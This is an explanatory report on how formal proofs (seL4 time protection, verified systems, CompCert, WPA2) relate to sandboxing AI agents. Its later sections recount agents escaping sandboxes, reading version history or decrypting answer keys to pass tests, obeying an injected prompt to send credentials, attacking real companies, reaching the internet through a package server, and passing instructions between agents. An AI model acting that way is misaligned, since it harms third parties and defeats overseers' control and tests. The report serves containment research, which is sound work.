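The theorem, which Isabelle has checked, applies to a kernel model extended with caches and time. It assumes that the original model protects confidentiality and that the addresses it touches reveal no secrets, that each domain touches only addresses in its own partition, and that the kernel switches domains correctly. Under these assumptions, the extended model also protects confidentiality. The theorem shows that the hardware state an attacker could measure contains no secret, but it does not model the attacker measuring time.

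The guarantee also depends on the hardware:

- An instruction must reset all the hidden state inside the core.
- The kernel must be able to divide the larger caches by colour.
- The kernel must have a reliable way to wait until a fixed time after the timer interrupt that starts a switch.
- The duration of each operation must depend only on the state that the model lists for it. For example, the time needed to reset the core may depend on the core's own state but not on the larger caches.

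Researchers at ETH Zürich added an instruction called `fence.t` to an open-source RISC-V processor to provide the reset and the wait. It closed every known timing channel on that processor and increased the silicon required by only 0.4%. Ordinary processors' instruction sets guarantee neither the reset nor the wait, so a proof that relies on these conditions doesn't automatically apply to the machines on which most agents run.

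### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Buckley and colleagues proved their result for a separate model, which still had to be connected to seL4's existing proofs. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection*, the project paused when its funding ran out and restarted in 2025 with money from Germany's Cyberagentur.

Connecting the proofs is hard partly because ordinary refinement shows that the C code behaves as specified, but not that it uses the same memory as the specification. Liang raises this problem for seL4's intermediate Haskell version in *Refining seL4's accounting of touched addresses for time protection*. Even if the Haskell version stays within a partition and the C program has the same behaviour, one still has to prove that the C program stays within the partition.

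The original plan was to update the set of touched addresses at every memory access. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, explains that this broke many existing proofs, which depended on reads leaving the state unchanged. After the team had repaired some of the breakages, more than 685 remained in the proofs about the abstract specification. The team now uses a fixed set and an invariant that the kernel's references never point outside it. As of September 2026, the team was still proving this invariant for the abstract specification and had not finished carrying it down to the C code.

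*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes a RISC-V platform that has `fence.t` and a large cache whose parts can vary in size and be flushed separately by the kernel. Separate flushing matters for the proof because Ge's method of preloading shared data turned out to be infeasible to verify without an exact model of how caches replace their contents. PlanV, a company, plans to verify the implementation of `fence.t`, and a RISC-V task group is considering adding the instruction to the standard.

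The current proof effort assumes complete isolation between domains, but useful programs usually need to communicate. Even a one-way connection is difficult to secure. If one domain writes to shared memory and another only reads it, the reads can push data out of the cache, and the writer can detect the change in speed. This leaks information from the reader back to the writer. In his 2025 thesis, Varun Sethu avoided this in seL4 by having the system copy data between separate buffers during a switch. There is no proof yet for such connections.

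### Preventing an action and keeping a secret

The theorems of the two main frameworks for agents do not cover timing. A contract's events record the time, but no clause refers to it. David and colleagues say that preventing timing leaks would require either rules about the pattern of events or a mechanism that makes their timing uniform. Moon and Varshney compare their omission of timing with seL4's exclusion of hardware faults and call it a standard limitation of formal verification. Work on time protection suggests that proofs could sometimes cover timing, if the hardware offers the right guarantees.

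How much the omission matters depends on the policy. If the coding agent must not delete a file, the deletion requires an event, which the monitor can block whenever it occurs. David and colleagues therefore keep their guarantee about permitted actions even against an attacker who observes all the agent's interactions, including their timing. They describe their guarantee about disclosure as limited against the same attacker, because the interaction itself reveals information. Preventing forbidden actions can also depend on preventing disclosure, since an outsider who learns a password may use it to do what the agent could not.

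Moon and Varshney include the theft of model weights and confidential context among the failures their method addresses. Their theorem covers attempts to send either one to a forbidden destination, but not leaks through the timing of permitted actions. Short secrets are much harder to protect from such leaks than long ones. At the 395 bits per second that Ge and colleagues measured, a 128-bit key would leak in a third of a second, while a terabyte of weights would take about 640 years. Other channels may be faster.

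Time protection would help if an agent shared a machine with programs that it must not send information to or spy on. It would not control the delays between the agent's own requests to an outside server. Similarly, in cloud computing, Ge and colleagues consider deliberate leaks from a customer's virtual machine impossible to prevent because it can communicate with the outside world. They aim only to stop it from learning its neighbours' secrets. If an agent has network access, it is safer to keep secrets out of its reach, as Strands Box does with passwords.

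## How verified software and agent sandboxes have failed in practice

Most of the flaws involving paths and inherited state were in unverified software. Software with a correctness proof is a better test of the method, because any bug in it exists despite the proof. Moon and Varshney identify three sources of failure: a failed proof, an effect outside the model and an incomplete policy. Researchers looking for bugs in verified systems found all three, and they also help explain what went wrong with AI agents in 2026.

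### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi each keep identical copies of a service on several servers, so that it survives if some servers fail. Chapar stores data on several servers and guarantees that a user who can see a reply can also see the message it answers.

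The researchers spent more than eight months searching for bugs. They read the code and documentation, noted each system's assumptions about its surroundings, and looked for ways those assumptions could be false. They also ran the systems with a fuzzer that duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and made system calls fail. When they found a bug in one system, they checked the others for it.

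| Location of the bugs | Number | Source of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | policy |
| Verification tools | 3 | proof |
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | model |

Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for bugs in the verified protocols themselves and found none. One year of bug reports for four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. Those systems are larger and have many more users, so the researchers do not compare the totals directly. They attribute the difference to redundancy, since a verified component can violate its proved properties only if the programmer makes a mistake and a matching mistake in the specification or verifier hides it.

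The connecting code had no such protection. Five of its 11 bugs involved communication, three involved the disk, and three involved limits on memory or message size. For example, Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the connecting code used a protocol that can duplicate packets, so an old update could overwrite a newer one. Verdi removed its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between would lose data. Verdi also separated commands with spaces and line breaks without checking for them in the client's text, so the server could read one request as several, and a tool wrapper with the same fault might carry out a second action that it never checked.

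Nine of the 11 bugs could make a server crash or hang. That is serious for a service that must stay available, but less so for a containment mechanism, as long as the agent can't act while the mechanism is down.

The bugs in the tools are more worrying for anyone who relies on a proof. IronFleet's build program stopped reading Dafny's output after the first message and missed a later one saying that the solver had crashed. It then reported the code as verified, even if the code asserted something plainly false. One cause of such crashes was that IronFleet's own package combined a 64-bit solver with 32-bit libraries. Dafny's rejection of a failed proof helps only if the surrounding scripts report it. Fonseca and colleagues recommend giving the tools a false claim to check that they reject it.

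One of the specification bugs was that IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. The code did so anyway, but the proof still succeeded after the researchers disabled this feature by changing seven lines. IronFleet's developers knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug. For an agent that makes payments, a similar omission would let a verified wrapper pay the same bill twice. The other bug was a check in a Chapar client program that was always true, much like the empty condition on tool calls in the PocketFlow experiment.

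Sixteen bugs in three prototypes are too few to give reliable proportions. The faulty parts were encouragingly small, though, typically a few hundred lines of code and a tiny fraction of the trusted base. Developers can test that much code thoroughly, and the researchers' own testing toolkit detects 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its connecting code.

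### CompCert: bugs at the edges of the proof

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) presents Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. A compiler whose output differed from the rest probably had a bug. In three years, the researchers reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at least once.

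One of these was CompCert, the verified compiler that Jitk uses. Six of its wrong-code bugs were in the front end, which translated C into the compiler's internal form and had no proof at the time. In one case, the compiled program treated −1 as greater than 1. Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which set no limit on the size of a number that must fit into 16 bits. The developers had correctly assumed that the assembler would reject numbers that were too large.

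Yang and colleagues found no errors in CompCert's optimisation stages, but they found some in those stages of every other compiler they tested. CompCert's main developer responded to their error reports partly by extending the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, the development version was the only compiler in which testing with Csmith had found no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time. Csmith did not generate programs with strings or floating-point numbers, so this result doesn't cover the whole language.

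### WPA2: two proofs and an unproved connection

WPA2 is a standard for protecting Wi-Fi networks. When a device joins a network, they exchange four messages, called a handshake, to agree on a key. They then encrypt each packet with that key and a packet number that goes up by one each time.

Researchers had proved two results about WPA2:

- The handshake produces a key K that stays secret, even if an attacker alters or replays messages.
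- The encryption is secure if no pair (K, n) of a key and a packet number is ever used twice.

In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that the condition in the second result could fail. A network resends the third handshake message if it gets no reply, and a device that received this message again would reinstall the same key and reset its packet number to zero. It then reused pairs of K and n, which could let an attacker decrypt traffic. K stayed secret, so the first result still held. According to *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017), nobody had found an attack on the handshake in over a decade, apart from guessing passwords.

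The cryptographer Matthew Green concludes in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) that the security proof for the WPA2 handshake seems correct, but that apparently nobody had looked closely at the handshake and the encryption protocol connected together. The standard also had no formal description of the handshake's states, so programmers worked from scattered fragments of pseudocode.

The repair was to install each key only once, but even this was difficult to get right. In *Release the Kraken*, Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) found that other combinations of messages could still cause a key to be reinstalled, and recommended modelling the standard formally. Researchers later built a model that includes both the handshake and the encryption. They found that the attacks work in the model without the countermeasures, and proved that the keys stay secret when the countermeasures are included.

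The same kind of gap could exist between an agent's wrapper and its sandbox. The wrapper's theorem assumes complete mediation, but the sandbox's theorem might prove only that the agent stays within its folders. Both could be true while the agent used a network connection that neither theorem covers.

### Agents that worked around restrictions

None of the agent incidents published in 2026 involved a sandbox with a refinement proof, so they provide no direct test of such proofs. They do indicate which failures a proof would have prevented.

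Anthropic reports that its models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and identified the benchmark they were taking in order to decrypt its answer key. It adds that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. A contract that denies everything by default helps because its author doesn't have to foresee each route. But it would not have protected the test answers if the agent was allowed to read the folder containing the version history.

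Other failures involved access that people had given the agent. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic argues that only limits on the environment could have stopped this, because the instruction came from the user and looked like ordinary work.

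In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude had attacked real organisations. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner. According to the extracts Willison published, Claude treated the systems it found as part of the exercise. Claude targeted one company because it had the same name as a fictional company in the test.

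OpenAI had a more serious incident, which Green (2026) recounts in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* Around April, agents in the company's training and evaluation systems began looking for a way onto the internet. By late May they had found one, through unknown flaws in the package server, their only permitted connection. They later broke into the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a benchmark. OpenAI staff had noticed unusual activity in May, but the company did not respond until July, when the agents' traffic crashed the server.

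### Containment and authority

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) divides such cases into containment failures, in which an agent reaches something it should not have been able to reach, and authority failures, in which it misuses access it legitimately has. CoSAI (2026) gives an example of an authority failure in which an Australian consumer agent, while booking a gym class, cancelled a stranger's reservation without being asked. The gym's software allowed this because it did not check whose reservation it was. No sandbox would have stopped the agent, since it had permission to use the booking service.

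The boundary between the classes is less clear than this example suggests. CoSAI counts one of Anthropic's evaluation incidents as a containment failure, but also notes that in most of the cases it describes, agents used network access that someone had provided, either deliberately or by mistake. For a proof, it matters more what the specification would have contained:

| Incident | What failed | Would a refinement proof have covered it? |
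|---|---|---|
| Credentials sent to an outside server | the agent could read the credentials and reach the server | yes, with a policy that excluded either one |
| OpenAI's package server | flaws in an unverified component | yes, if the proof covered the server's code instead of trusting it |
| Internet access in Anthropic's evaluations | only the prompt ruled out internet access | no, but stating the assumptions would have given people a reason to test the connection |
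| Answers in the version history | the policy allowed the agent to read them | no |
| Cancelled gym reservation | the permission did not depend on whose reservation it was | only if the policy and the events included the owner |

Formal methods could also address the last case. A wrapper like LeanGuard could require that a reservation belong to the customer the agent is acting for, but somebody has to think of that rule, and the software has to record the owner reliably. If the content of a permitted action is harmful, even a detailed event record may not help, and a language model may have to inspect the content, as in many of Tether's benchmark runs.

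CoSAI recommends that when one agent delegates work to another, the second agent's authority should never be broader than the first's. David and colleagues define this relation between two contracts as refinement, so their theorem could support at least this part of the advice. CoSAI also recommends testing before each run that the sandbox blocks what it is meant to block. Such a test would probably have revealed the open connection in Anthropic's evaluations.

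### Does the remaining assumption weaken as models improve?

Moon and Varshney argue that methods based on a model's behaviour depend on assumptions that become harder to verify as models become more capable. Their own method assumes that the specification matches the running software. They call this match "a property of deterministic code that does not weaken with model capability".

This is correct in the narrow sense that a better model can't break an exact match. The bugs Fonseca found and the gaps in CompCert existed regardless of who was looking for them, and developers could repair them once people found them. Moon and Varshney similarly note that mismatches leave something to audit and fix.

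But if the match is not exact, a more capable agent is more likely to find the gap. CoSAI describes a test in which some frontier models, without being told to, discovered that a sandbox's system-call filter did not check the processor architecture. The sandbox's builders had left out this check even though the kernel's documentation had warned about the omission for a decade. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits who tested whether GPT 5.6-Cyber could escape a virtual machine. The model succeeded so often that the researcher concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain such an agent. This weakens Anthropic's argument that standard layers deserve trust because of their long record.

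The evidence is mixed. In the test CoSAI describes, newer models tried more of the standard attacks but did not find the flaw in the filter, possibly because of their safety training. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, thinks an openly available model from 2025 could have carried out a sandbox escape like the one at OpenAI. If so, the escape depended more on the sandbox's weakness than on the model's ability.

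Besides deterministic code, the assumption covers how people configure the network, what other programs do at the same time and, as Spectre showed, how the hardware behaves. Anthropic's evaluation incidents came from a misunderstanding between two organisations, which no analysis of the wrapper's code would have revealed. A false assumption is more dangerous with a more capable model, although the model's capability doesn't make the assumption any less likely to be true.

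### Separate sandboxes with a shared cache

One concern in Green's essay on AI safety arguments is that agents in separate sandboxes can influence each other. In the OpenAI incident, agents left instructions for one another in a shared store of software packages, and these changed what the other agents did.

In a passage Willison quotes, Green argues that this supplies the two halves of a worm, a program that spreads itself from one computer to the next. One half is text that takes control of an agent, and the other is an agent that passes the text on. Email or shared documents could replace the package store, and personal agents could replace the agents in training. Green notes that OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will pass on self-copying instructions, although nobody has yet observed this outside experiments.

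A proof about each sandbox separately would not rule this out. If every agent's contract allows it to read from and write to the package store, each message is a permitted write followed by a permitted read, and every trace satisfies its contract. As with WPA2, the problem is in the connection between parts that people examined separately.

However, a specification could cover the connection by requiring that the store be read-only for agents, or that each agent have its own copy. A refinement proof could then show that the mechanism enforces this. If agents have to exchange data, a policy like Tether's could label anything from another agent as untrusted and restrict what an agent may do after reading it. This would limit the damage from a worm without having to recognise the text that carries it. Green's argument therefore supports writing specifications for groups of agents more strongly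 than it supports doubting containment itself.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs to cover much more than software effects. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues argued for guaranteed safe AI, in which a verifier would prove that an AI system satisfies a safety specification according to a mathematical model of the world. Critics such as Andrew Dickson doubt that proofs about models can hold for the physical world.

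The record of verified software gives each side some support. The absence of bugs in the verified protocols and in CompCert's optimiser suggests that the proofs worked very well where the model was accurate. But people made mistakes in modelling things far simpler than the physical world, such as a network that duplicates packets or the width of a number in a processor instruction. Both were documented, and developers could test their assumptions about them in an afternoon. A model of how an agent's actions affect people's health or a country's economy would have neither advantage, so the critics' doubt about such guarantees seems well founded.

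Containment requires less modelling. Proving that an agent can't send a file to an unapproved server requires a model of the machine and its network connections, but not of what the recipient would do with the file. Moon and Varshney cite Dalrymple and colleagues mainly on a different obstacle, the labour of writing specifications and proofs. AI has since reduced that labour considerably. The incidents of 2026 suggest that the harder work is now finding out what a deployed agent can reach and deciding what it should be allowed to do there.
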